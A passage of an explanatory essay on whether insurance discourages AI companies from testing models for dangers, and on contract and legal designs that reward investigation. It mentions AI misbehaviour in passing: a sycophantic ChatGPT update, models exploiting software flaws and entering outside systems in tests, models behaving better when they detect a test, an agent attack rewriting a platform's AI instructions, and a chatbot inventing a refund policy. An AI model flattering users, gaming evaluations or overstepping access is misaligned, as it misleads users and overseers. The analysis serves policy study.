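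Wagner's argument applies best to harms that are slow and difficult to trace, such as thousands of people gradually becoming more isolated because of a chatbot. Proving that would probably require a large study, and the developer has most of the data. The argument applies less well when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, because the family may have the transcript. They would still have to prove that the conversation contributed to the injury, but they would not need the developer's research to know what the chatbot wrote.

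The evidence from cybersecurity needs the least adjustment to apply to AI. AI developers already have engineers who need written findings and lawyers who may have to defend those findings in court, and a serious incident will probably lead to an insurance claim. If developers behave like the companies that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, they will keep investigating, particularly after an incident. Signs that they were avoiding disclosure would be reports without recommendations, results shared with only a few people, and conversations that nobody writes down.

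## Do AI companies avoid testing or recording dangers?

The few companies that build the most powerful AI models, known as frontier developers, test them a great deal and publish many of the results. This shows that concern about insurance has not stopped them from looking for dangers, but they may still avoid particular tests. Companies that deploy AI are far more numerous but publish much less, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys.

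### What developers have published

Leading developers usually release a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. Some also publish risk reports, which assess how dangerous their models are.

AI companies have disclosed some findings that a company trying to keep bad news from its insurer would not have wanted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, a clear example of a material circumstance. Trout and colleagues report that models of this class have done so in every major operating system and web browser when their safeguards were off. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could repair their systems. Anthropic and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests, even though the owners of those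 systems might sue.

Developers have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements covering four outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

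In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will keep its embedded evaluators but won't slow development unless the whole industry does.

Outside assessments make it harder for an AI company to stay ignorant of its risks. Once an assessor has seen a bad result, the company can't easily tell an insurer that nobody knew about it.

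A developer that skips a test can't count on a fault staying hidden, because outsiders can also test the model after its release without the developer's permission. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had better safeguards.

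All this shows that frontier developers investigate many dangers. But a system card leaves out the tests a company decided against, and Meta's 180 studies of virtual reality showed that a large number of studies is little proof that a company hasn't avoided others.

### What developers leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Redaction is a different problem from strategic ignorance, because Anthropic had the information it kept from the public, and a company can't redact a material fact from what it tells its insurer.

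Some safety staff have left and complained. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The complaint is serious, especially given his job, but it is too general to show strategic ignorance. That would take evidence that managers cancelled a particular test because they feared the result.

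The closest documented case may be an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the company's pre-release checks specifically measured flattery, and it launched the update because its other tests and a trial with users had looked good.

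Much like the developer in the opening example, OpenAI's staff suspected a problem but had not measured it. However, the company described this as a mistake rather than a decision to avoid bad news, and it then published more about what had gone wrong than a company trying to stay ignorant probably would have.

Nothing in these episodes suggests that insurance played a part. Anthropic gave competition between developers as its reason for the redactions, and OpenAI said the flattery problem came from trusting the wrong tests.

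### What surveys say about deployers

*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites the consultancy McKinsey's figure that 88 percent of organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of their business. Very few of them build the models.

Trout and colleagues rely on several surveys to argue that deployers are unprepared and want insurance. The figures come from these places:

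| Where the figure comes from | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Market Association | Its members, 94 percent of them underwriters | Nearly half think their policyholders manage AI risk adequately |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | Businesses | One in five have a mature model for governing autonomous AI agents |
| World Economic Forum article, January 2026 | Business leaders | About 60 percent have deliberately slowed AI projects over possible errors and malfunctions |
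| World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* | Business leaders | 87 percent named AI-related weaknesses as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025 |
| Geneva Association, an insurance research body, October 2025 | Business leaders | Over 90 percent want insurance designed for generative AI |

The first two figures suggested that underwriters were guessing. Trout and colleagues accept that underwriters choosing better-run companies may explain part of the gap, though they doubt it explains all of it. The two surveys also cover different things. A bank with a supervised help desk could truthfully say that it has no mature model for governing autonomous agents, because it doesn't use any. The paper's lead author also works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial reason to stress how unprepared companies are.

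None of these figures measures testing. The World Economic Forum figure on slower projects comes closest, since it suggests that many deployers worry about malfunctions and act on that worry. But a company can slow a project to run more tests or just to wait for a better model. A company can also have an excellent governance policy without ever testing its chatbot.

Deployers can pay outside firms to test their AI systems. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK offer this, but few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service. A deployer may therefore not know whether it has bought a good test.

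Some deployers have missed faults that testing might have found. The security firm Code Wall used an autonomous agent to attack an AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey had built for its staff and that more than 40,000 people used. Within two hours the agent could read and change the platform's database, including the instructions that governed how the AI behaved. Air Canada's customer service chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. Outsiders cannot tell from either case whether the company avoided testing or tested for the wrong things.

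Some deployers may assume that the developer has already done the testing. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and their system cards are long and reassuringly technical. But those cards describe the model before a deployer, such as a bank, has connected it to customer records and told it how to answer questions about tax. The developer can't test every such setup, and the bank may not realise that nobody has tested its own.

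### How much cover do developers have to lose?

OpenAI is the only frontier developer whose amount of AI cover has been widely reported. The $300 million figure mentioned earlier comes from people familiar with its policy, but Insurance Journal reports that another person said the amount was significantly lower. All of these sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits against the company.

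According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI has considered insuring itself with part of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A company that pays its own losses has no outside insurer to inform. If OpenAI set up its own insurance company and that company bought reinsurance, a duty to disclose could return, because the reinsurer would want to know about the same risks.

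Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company had to pay part of it from its own funds. EconoFact says it is unclear how much.

In the same filing Anthropic also disclosed these exposures:

- It has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no upper limit.
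- The cost of its directors' and officers' insurance is rising. This cover pays when investors or others sue the people who run a company.
- A severe incident could be more than all insurers together could afford, or would know how, to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that, no insurer could complain that the company had hidden the general danger of its technology. But the warning would not excuse Anthropic from disclosing a specific bad result, just as a manufacturer that described its products as "valves" could not rely on that word to disclose that they went into petrochemical plants.

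The figures for Anthropic's policies are not widely known, but suppose it also had $300 million of cover, paid $30 million a year for it, and had its premium tripled after a bad test result. The extra $60 million would equal about eight hours of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or three days of its operating profit, going by Mowshowitz's figures. If Anthropic lost the whole policy because of the result, it would have to bear up to $300 million of losses that the insurer would have paid, with about $131 billion on hand to cover them.

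Insurance also makes little difference when the loss is very large. A developer with $300 million of cover that faced a $10 billion claim would bear 97 percent of the loss itself. In the earlier example, testing and repairing saved an uninsured developer an average of £3 million. A developer insured for only 3 percent of the loss would still save £2.9 million, even if the insurer ignored the repair.

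Smaller claims, however, can fit within the policy limit. Trout and colleagues think that each wrongful death lawsuit over a chatbot could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. A $300 million policy could pay for 30 settlements of $10 million each. The evaluation in the opening example tests how a chatbot treats suicidal users in long conversations, and even a large developer might find its insurance for that kind of harm worth protecting. This is still a weak reason for the company as a whole to avoid the evaluation, but it may be a stronger one for the manager who has to find the money for next year's premium.

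### How exclusions change the incentive

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. An insurer may therefore have to pay for a loss involving AI under a policy that neither clearly includes nor excludes it, which Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a silent-AI exposure in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Much of it was in cyber, professional and general liability policies.

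Insurers began filing exclusions for AI as claims increased. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits involving AI in 2025, 140 percent more than in 2024. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote exclusions for general liability policies that remove cover for harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed its own exclusion. Phillips points out that not all of the 60 or more insurance groups that filed AI exclusions have started using them.

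Some insurers still offer cover for AI losses, however. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, and found 14 products that publicly offered cover for some AI losses. Three people classified each combination, mostly from public materials such as insurers' product pages. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this measures what insurers advertise, not what they would pay, so actual cover is probably smaller.

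If a policy already excludes everything a chatbot might do, a bad evaluation of the chatbot puts little of the company's cover at risk. The insurer isn't covering the chatbot, so the result would usually not be material to the price of the rest of the policy. It might still be material if it suggested that the company's managers were generally careless.

A deployer's cover is most at risk before its insurer adds an AI exclusion. A policy that does not mention AI may well cover the deployer's chatbot, and reporting a bad test result could prompt the insurer to remove that cover. Withholding the result is also riskier under such a policy, because the deployer could lose part or all of a cyber policy that protects it against ordinary hackers too. A deployer in this position has a stronger reason not to test than one with no AI cover. Many deployers were probably in this position at the end of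 2026, because so many insurers were still deciding whether to use their exclusions.

This uncertainty about cover may not last. Insurance was once similarly unclear about cyberattacks, and Leung and colleagues describe how Lloyd's told the market to state, by 2020, whether one large class of property reinsurance covered them. If Lloyd's or a regulator did the same for AI, deployers would know whether they had any cover to protect.

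Exclusions also affect what a company records. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure in the developer's model, because one fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. They add that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without good logs, the automatic records of what an AI system did. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a deployer with poor logs could get its claim paid more easily.

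Poor logs can also hurt the deployer. Phillips warns that a broadly worded exclusion lets an insurer dispute a claim simply because an AI tool was involved, even when human error was the main cause. A company in that dispute would want records showing that an employee made the mistake.

### What insurers ask about AI

Many insurers have asked their customers little about AI. Trout and colleagues quote an assessment that many managers responsible for insurers' overall exposure do not know how large it is, because "they're not asking those questions and they have no data".

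Some underwriters do ask about AI. Beazley, for example, has structured questions on AI governance. But the questions vary, and in July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging the industry bodies ACORD and the Lloyd's Market Association to develop standard application forms. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about the safeguards on an AI system, how well the company's staff understand AI, and how the company governs its use of AI.

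A company can answer questions about governance without testing anything. If the form asks whether it has an AI policy, the company can quickly write one, and the insurer would learn very little about how the chatbot behaves. Companies can satisfy such questions with paperwork, but investigating doesn't directly put them at a disadvantage, as it does when the form asks about known failures.

In the UK, the duty of fair presentation applies even if the insurer does not ask, so a deployer with a bad test result may have to volunteer it. According to Phillips, nearly 83 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, have recently described AI to investors as a material risk. "Material" has a slightly different legal meaning for investors, but a company that warned its shareholders about AI would struggle to argue that it did not realize its insurer might want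 to know.

### Other reasons to test, or not to

The pressure to release models quickly probably gives frontier developers a much stronger reason than insurance does to avoid a bad evaluation result. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations show that it needs more testing. Anthropic warned investors that such choices could harm its competitive position and customer relationships. A developer can avoid that harm by not running the evaluation, or by running it after the launch.

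A delay would worry Anthropic because its sales are sensitive to the quality of its latest model. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow, and he says its models compared less well with its rivals' at the time. A month's delay could cost the company far more than any plausible increase in premium.

Governments can also respond to bad results in ways that hurt a developer. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the US government barred foreigners from using the company's most advanced models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them for nearly three weeks. Trout and colleagues write that officials seemed to doubt whether the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI were strong enough. A developer might conclude from this that it shouldn't publish dangerous findings, or equally that it needs better evidence that its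 safeguards work, which it can get only by testing them. Some laws also require tests, which leaves developers less choice.

Business customers give developers a reason to test. Many of these customers have slowed their own projects because they fear malfunctions, so a developer that can show them convincing test results may win the sale. The uncapped indemnities also encourage testing, because a developer that must cover other people's losses without limit gains directly from preventing them. The threat of lawsuits has the same effect, at least on a developer that intends to fix what it finds.

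Most deployers have less at stake in any single launch than OpenAI or Anthropic, and they may skip tests for ordinary reasons, such as cost or a lack of staff who can run them. But insurance matters more to deployers, particularly to a small software company whose policy covers nearly every claim it might face. The theory predicts that such a company would be the most tempted to leave a worrying behaviour untested until after renewal. Finding out whether any do would require a survey asking deployers what they tested, when they tested it, and when their insurance came up for renewal.

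## How can insurers reward investigation?

When a company does not look for dangers, its insurer pays for most of the harm that follows. The insurer also writes the contract, so it can change what the company gains or loses by testing. Some contract terms only give the company a reason to test, while others also give it a reason to fix what it finds.

The company with the possible £100 million loss illustrates the difference. In this example, its model is again equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the fair premium is £10 million if it is dangerous, £2 million if it is safe and £3 million after a £1 million repair. An evaluation now costs £500,000, including a retest after any repair. If the company is fully insured and its insurer ignores repairs, it pays £6 million a year without testing and an average of £6.5 million with testing.

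### Charging more for an untested model

The insurer could ask whether the company has run certain named tests, and charge more if it has not. A £1 million surcharge would bring the cost of never testing to £7 million, which is £500,000 more than the cost of testing. An owner who dislikes gambling on her premium would need a larger surcharge, and the one with £11 million would test only if it were more than about £1.7 million.

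The insurer has to describe the test precisely. If it asks only whether the company has tested "long conversations", the company can truthfully answer yes after testing only five.

A surcharge for not testing gives a company no reason to fix the problems it finds if the insurer ignores fixes when setting the premium.

Rival insurers may undercut the surcharge, because an untested model costs only £6 million on average to cover. But an insurer charging £6 million would lose money if the companies that refuse to test are more likely than average to have dangerous models. If three-quarters of them do, the fair premium for that group is £8 million. Surcharges are therefore easiest to sustain for cheap tests that most companies already run, because refusing one suggests that the company expects a bad result.

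### Making the test a condition of cover

An insurer can go further and refuse to cover a company that has not tested. Suppose, as before, that being uninsured would cost the company £20 million in lost customers. Adding the £6 million expected loss, never testing would cost it £26 million, so the company will pay for almost any evaluation.

This requirement works only on companies that need insurance. A company that could go without cover and pay its own losses already has reason to test. The requirement is least effective for a company that could not pay a large claim and whose customers do not ask about insurance.

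The most developed AI example is AIUC-1, a standard for companies that build or deploy AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and two of his co-authors. As Trout and colleagues describe it, a company earns the certificate only if its system reaches set scores in standardised evaluations, which testers repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. AIUC-1 addresses false answers by calling for specific safeguards, such as showing users the source of a claim, and third-party evaluations. The international standard ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no minimum score and does not mention false answers.

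An insurer could require AIUC-1 certification or use it to speed up underwriting. But the standard is for businesses that use someone else's model, and it has no controls for the companies that supply those models. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is more burdensome than the alternatives and that companies have to keep up with its changes.

If an insurer requires companies to pass a test, those that expect to fail may not apply, or may look for a less demanding insurer, and then nobody learns about the faults the test would have found. The insurer can instead require only that companies run the test, and decide what to charge after seeing the results.

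Conditions can also hurt honest companies. A company that runs its quarterly evaluation a week late might lose cover for an unrelated data leak. But under the UK's Insurance Act, an insurer usually cannot rely on a breach of a safety condition if the company shows that the breach could not have made the loss more likely in the circumstances.

### Sending in the insurer's own testers

If the insurer tests the model itself or sends an independent auditor, the company cannot choose to stay ignorant of its risks and keep its cover. It has to give the testers access, and the insurer sets the premium based on what they find. This also makes a later dispute about non-disclosure less likely, because the insurer should already have the testers' report.

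For decades, nuclear insurers have inspected the plants they insure. Owners of American nuclear power plants buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that sends its own engineers to the plants. The pool's *Engineering for Safety* explains that the inspections inform underwriting and pricing. The engineers also recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful.

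The results affect what each plant pays. Trout and colleagues write in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the pool gives each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The factor correlates with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so the engineers' ratings seem to reflect actual safety. Trout and colleagues say engineering safety reports can affect premiums by up to about 40 percent, citing Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (2023), a history of the partnership between government, insurers and power companies. That figure is a maximum, so most plants' premiums presumably vary by less.

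Nuclear insurers also judged the overall danger well when they had very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report from the 1970s had estimated once every 20,000 years. Trout recounts that when the regulator reviewed what had actually happened in 1992, the insurers' estimate was closer.

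Inspection would be harder for AI insurers than for nuclear insurers. A reactor changes little between inspections, while a developer may replace its model several times a year. Developers may also worry about showing trade secrets to an insurer's staff, and the staff may not know how to test a model properly. An outside auditor can supply the expertise, but one that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), adds that competitors can copy an insurer's safety advice, policyholders may resent it, and giving it can expose the insurer to liability.

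### Lowering the price after a repair

The £100 million company benefits most from a contract in which the insurer promises, before the test, to cover a repaired model at cost. Testing then costs the company an average of £3.5 million, including the evaluation, compared with £6 million if it never tests. A smaller discount for repair still makes testing worthwhile, as long as the premium for a repaired model is below £8 million.

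An insurer's promise to reward investigation is worth little if the insurer sets the price before engineers can fix the problems they find. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A company that fixes the problems in that time keeps its terms, and one that does not may face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

Real insurers give smaller discounts than the one in this example. Suppose the insurer takes a fixed percentage off the £6 million premium for any model that passes, whether at the first attempt or after a repair. The company spends £500,000 on the evaluation and has an even chance of needing the £1 million repair, so it spends £1 million on average to earn the discount. The discount therefore has to be more than about 17 percent of the premium to exceed that cost.

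| Discount for passing | Where insurers have offered it | Average saving from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Nuclear power, at most | £1.4 million |
| 25 percent | Cyber insurance, at most, for excellent security | £0.5 million |
| 15 percent | Malpractice cover for American anaesthetists, at the low end | None: testing costs £0.1 million more |

Anaesthetists earned insurance discounts of 15 to 25 percent by following safety practices that their professional society had developed from insurers' claims records. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many people regard the project as a major reason for the fall. However, it is easier to design a discount for following a known practice than one for finding an unknown fault.

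A company could earn the credit without fixing the underlying fault. If its engineers know which conversations the model failed, they can train it to handle only those. The retest therefore needs to use conversations the engineers have not seen.

### Promising not to punish an honest finding

An insurer could also promise not to avoid the policy, cancel it or raise the price before renewal because of a result that the company shares in good faith. Notice of circumstances offers some protection once a danger may already have hurt someone. The insurer's promise would also protect a company that reports a failed evaluation before it has led to any harm.

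On its own, the promise removes a penalty but adds no reward. If the company tests on the first day of the policy and repairs the model when necessary, it spends an extra £1 million on average and gets nothing back that year, because it has already paid its £6 million premium. The insurer's expected claims fall by £3.5 million, so it could pay for both the evaluation and the repair and still expect to save £2.5 million. The company would then have no financial reason to refuse, at least until renewal, when it would have to disclose the result and might face a higher premium.

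A company could abuse the promise by buying a policy first and testing for a suspected fault afterwards. That is better for users than no test, but the insurer will have charged too little for the cover. If the insurer excludes faults that the company already suspected, the two sides may argue about what the company suspected and when.

The nuclear industry has some experience of how confidentiality affects candour. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams review each plant. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) says that INPO worded these reports very carefully because chief executives were nervous about what they might contain. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive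 later said that this led to "more open and candid" discussions, though he was not a neutral judge.

INPO still showed the chief executives each other's grades from the reviews at an annual meeting, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment". Trout and colleagues say that this system, which included an industry-owned mutual insurer, rewarded good performance with insurance discounts. An AI insurer could similarly base its price on a summary score and leave the transcripts with the engineers. Under UK law, the insurer should state clearly that it waives disclosure of the rest, because a company that handed over only the score could otherwise be in breach of its disclosure duty.

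American nuclear plants became safer after 1979, but Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers between plant owners and changes in how the owners earned money. Their account supports the claim that confidentiality made the reviews franker, but it is weaker evidence of how many accidents this prevented.

### Insuring against the premium rise

A company that fears a higher premium could also buy insurance against the increase. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed this for genetic tests in *Genetic Testing: An Economic and Contractarian Analysis* (1994). Before taking a test, people would buy a policy that pays them if the result is bad. John Cochrane's *Time-Consistent Health Insurance* (1995) applied a similar idea to long illnesses. When bad news raises someone's future premiums, their insurer would pay them a lump sum to make up the difference, and they could use the money to buy cover from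 any insurer.

Suppose the insurer of the £100 million company ignores repairs and charges a premium of £10 million after a bad test result or £2 million after a good one. Before testing, the company pays £4 million for a separate policy that pays it £8 million if the result is bad. Its total insurance cost, net of any payout, is then £6 million whatever the test shows. This removes the classification risk, which the cautious owner would have paid £1 million to avoid. But the company still has to pay for the evaluation, so never testing remains £500,000 cheaper.

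Insurance against a bad evaluation result works better when insurers also give credit for repairs. With that credit, the company pays £4 million after a bad result, including the repair, or £2 million after a good one. If it buys a £1 million policy that pays out £2 million after a bad result, it spends £3 million either way, plus the cost of the evaluation.

Too large a payment would give the company a strong reason to fail the test. If the policy still paid £8 million and cost £4 million, the company would pay nothing overall after a bad result and £6 million after a good one. Unlike someone taking a genetic test, an AI company could fail on purpose, by choosing an unusually harsh test or switching off a safeguard beforehand. The policy would therefore need an independent tester and a fixed definition of failure.

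The seller would also have to worry about customers who already suspect a fault. A new testing method could make many companies' models fail in the same month, and the seller would have few customers to spread that loss across.

### Which contracts make testing cheaper?

The next table shows the company's average annual cost, including the evaluation and any repair that would save the company money. Except where noted, the insurer ignores repairs.

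| Contract | Never tests | Tests | Does the company have a reason to repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | £6 million | £6.5 million | No |
| £1 million surcharge for not testing | £7 million | £6.5 million | No |
| Test required for cover | £26 million, without cover | £6.5 million | No |
| Credit for repairs | £6 million | £3.5 million | Yes |
| No penalty before renewal | £6 million | £6.5 million | No |
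| No penalty before renewal, and the insurer pays for the test and repair | £6 million | £6 million | No, but it costs nothing |
| Insurance against the premium rise | £6 million | £6.5 million, whatever the result | No |
| Insurance against the premium rise, with credit for repairs | £6 million | £3.5 million, whatever the result | Yes |

An insurer that requires a test could also require the repair, which would protect users better than the third row suggests.

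### AI policies already on sale

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. It mainly covers model drift, in which a system gradually gets worse because the data it receives no longer resembles the data it was trained on. Such a policy gives a company a reason to measure its system's performance, because it could hardly claim for a decline without those measurements. However, insuring accuracy does not encourage a company to look for dangers that its accuracy figures do not capture.

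Armilla launched liability cover with backing from Lloyd's insurers in April 2025, and AIUC announced itself three months later. Leung and colleagues found that Armilla emphasises false answers and broader AI liability in its public materials. An insurer covering those risks has good reason to want test results. But a company's incentive to test depends on how much its premium changes after a bad result, and again after it fixes the problem.

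### Can a company cheat the test?

Once a test score affects the premium, companies have a reason to improve the score without improving the model. They can train on the test questions or submit a more cautious version than the one they sell. The model may also behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company intended this.

Insurers can make cheating harder by changing the test questions, testing the version that customers use, and comparing the results with logs of real conversations. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get some of this information, such as how often safeguards block a request, directly from the companies that supply the models. This would show what happens in ordinary use but miss harmful replies that no safeguard caught.

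An imperfect test can still be worth running. Suppose a quarter of dangerous models pass. One in five of the models that pass is then dangerous, so the fair premium after a good result rises from £2 million to £3.6 million. If the insurer credits repairs, the £100 million company pays an average of £4.25 million when it tests, still well below £6 million. But the insurer has to know roughly what share of dangerous models pass. If it assumes that every model that passes is safe, it will charge too little, and users of the dangerous models that passed may be less careful than before.

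### Will competition strip out the requirements?

An insurer that demands expensive tests may lose customers to one that does not. Trout and colleagues say this happened in cyber insurance, where underwriters had little power to insist on better security when insurers were competing hard for business. The researchers think the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 would have done less damage if underwriters had been able to spread multi-factor authentication earlier.

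The nuclear example is of limited help here because AI companies can switch insurers. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor for liability cover, so a plant owner who dislikes its inspectors cannot go elsewhere.

Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to press for minimum requirements, since competition law restricts what rival insurers can agree among themselves. Reinsurers may have enough power to do this, because cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to them and so cannot easily ignore their conditions. But reinsurers also compete with each other, and they too may relax their standards when business is scarce.

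Competition is less likely to undermine credit for repairs than a surcharge or a requirement, because an insurer that gives this credit can win customers from one that does not.

### Did cyber insurers make anyone safer?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. As Trout summarises them, premiums will depend mainly on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industry it serves.

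If insurers set premiums by a company's size and not by its safety work, insurance will do little to encourage investigation. A company that tests and repairs its model would pay the same as a company of the same size that does neither.

Trout replies that insurers can require a safeguard even when they cannot price it, as they eventually did with multi-factor authentication. He also argues that premiums based on size would at least discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. The first reply is stronger here because an insurer could require an evaluation in the same way, while premiums based on size give a company no reason to test. Trout expects insurers to improve safety more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders than for ordinary product accidents, where customers and courts already put pressure on the maker.

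Trout and colleagues defend the cyber insurers by citing their loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The best quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out an average of 29 percent. The gap between that group and the worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues infer that careful underwriting and advice to customers led to fewer and smaller claims.

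This comparison is weak evidence because it sorts insurers by the result it is meant to explain. If 20 equally skilled insurers had different luck each year, five would still have the best results and five the worst, and the gap between those groups would widen in a year of heavy losses. An insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more or chooses safer customers, without making any of them safer.

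A survey of German businesses, which Trout and colleagues also cite, is more relevant. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent among insured businesses and by about 250 percent across the economy. But careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn away careless ones.

Criminals may also demand larger ransoms from companies that have cyber insurance, which could cancel out some of the benefit of better security. Much of AI liability insurance does not have this problem, because the harms it covers, such as a chatbot's harm to suicidal users, are not caused by criminals targeting insured developers.

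The best argument for expecting more from AI insurers is that they can factor test results directly into their prices. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that starts with the cost of a typical loss, the chance of a loss each time someone uses the system, and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the type of system, the industry and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. Insurers can use red teaming to help judge how bad a failure could be, and other evaluations to estimate how often failures happen.

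Suppose a chatbot has 12,000 long conversations a year with users in despair, and an evaluation finds that it fails in 6 percent of them. That suggests 720 failures a year. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a £2 million claim, the expected claims are £1.44 million a year. A repair that cuts the failure rate to 1 percent reduces them to £240,000. The new score already lowers the premium, so the insurer does not have to decide separately to credit the repair.

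The least certain figure is the one in 1,000 harmful replies that leads to an injury and a lawsuit. Evaluations can't measure this rate, which is one reason Trout and colleagues want insurers to share incident records. If the true rate is one in 100, the insurer is charging a tenth of what it should. But the repair cuts expected claims by five-sixths at either rate, so the insurer can offer the right percentage discount for fixing the fault even if its overall price is badly wrong.

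## Can the law protect or require investigation?

An insurer can reward testing only among its own customers, and it cannot stop regulators or injured people from using the results against them. Legislators can protect companies that investigate their risks, so that a bad result harms them less, or require a whole industry to investigate. American law has tried protections for factories, hospitals and pilots, while the newer laws on AI mostly rely on obligations.

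### Factories that inspect themselves

A factory that checks its own waste pipes may discover that it is breaking the law, and its report would help a regulator fine it. In 1993 Oregon became the first state to protect such reports, and about half the states eventually passed similar laws. Some created an audit privilege, which keeps a voluntary environmental audit out of court. Others granted immunity from penalties to companies that report and fix the violations they find. The privilege usually doesn't cover measurements the law already requires, and a company can lose it by committing fraud or leaving the problem uncorrected.

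The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed audit privileges because they keep evidence secret. Its 1995 Audit Policy instead reduces fines for companies that disclose and correct their violations. A company must normally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If it found the violation through a systematic audit, the agency waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. Otherwise, the agency reduces that part by 75 percent. The company may still have to hand over any money it saved by breaking the law, and it gets no reduction for repeat violations or those that caused serious harm.

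The evidence on these shields is mixed. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that facilities audited more in states with audit laws than elsewhere. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) found that most of the violations companies disclosed under the federal policy were minor, and many were failures to report or keep records. But *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) found that immunity made facilities more likely to disclose violations, as did recent inspections and other enforcement. Short and Toffel later found that companies that disclosed violations then improved their environmental performance, although such companies may have been more conscientious to begin with.

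If Short and Toffel are right, legal protection for companies that investigate their own risks works best when a company also thinks someone else may find the problem. AI developers have less reason to expect that, because few regulators inspect their models.

### Hospitals and pilots

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send reports about errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them and advises the hospital. The reports are confidential, and plaintiffs generally cannot use them in court. The Act does not protect the patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment they received.

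In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations. About 80 percent of those hospitals said the organisation's advice had helped prevent further harm. That is the hospitals' own opinion, and we can't infer from it whether they investigated more than they would have without the Act.

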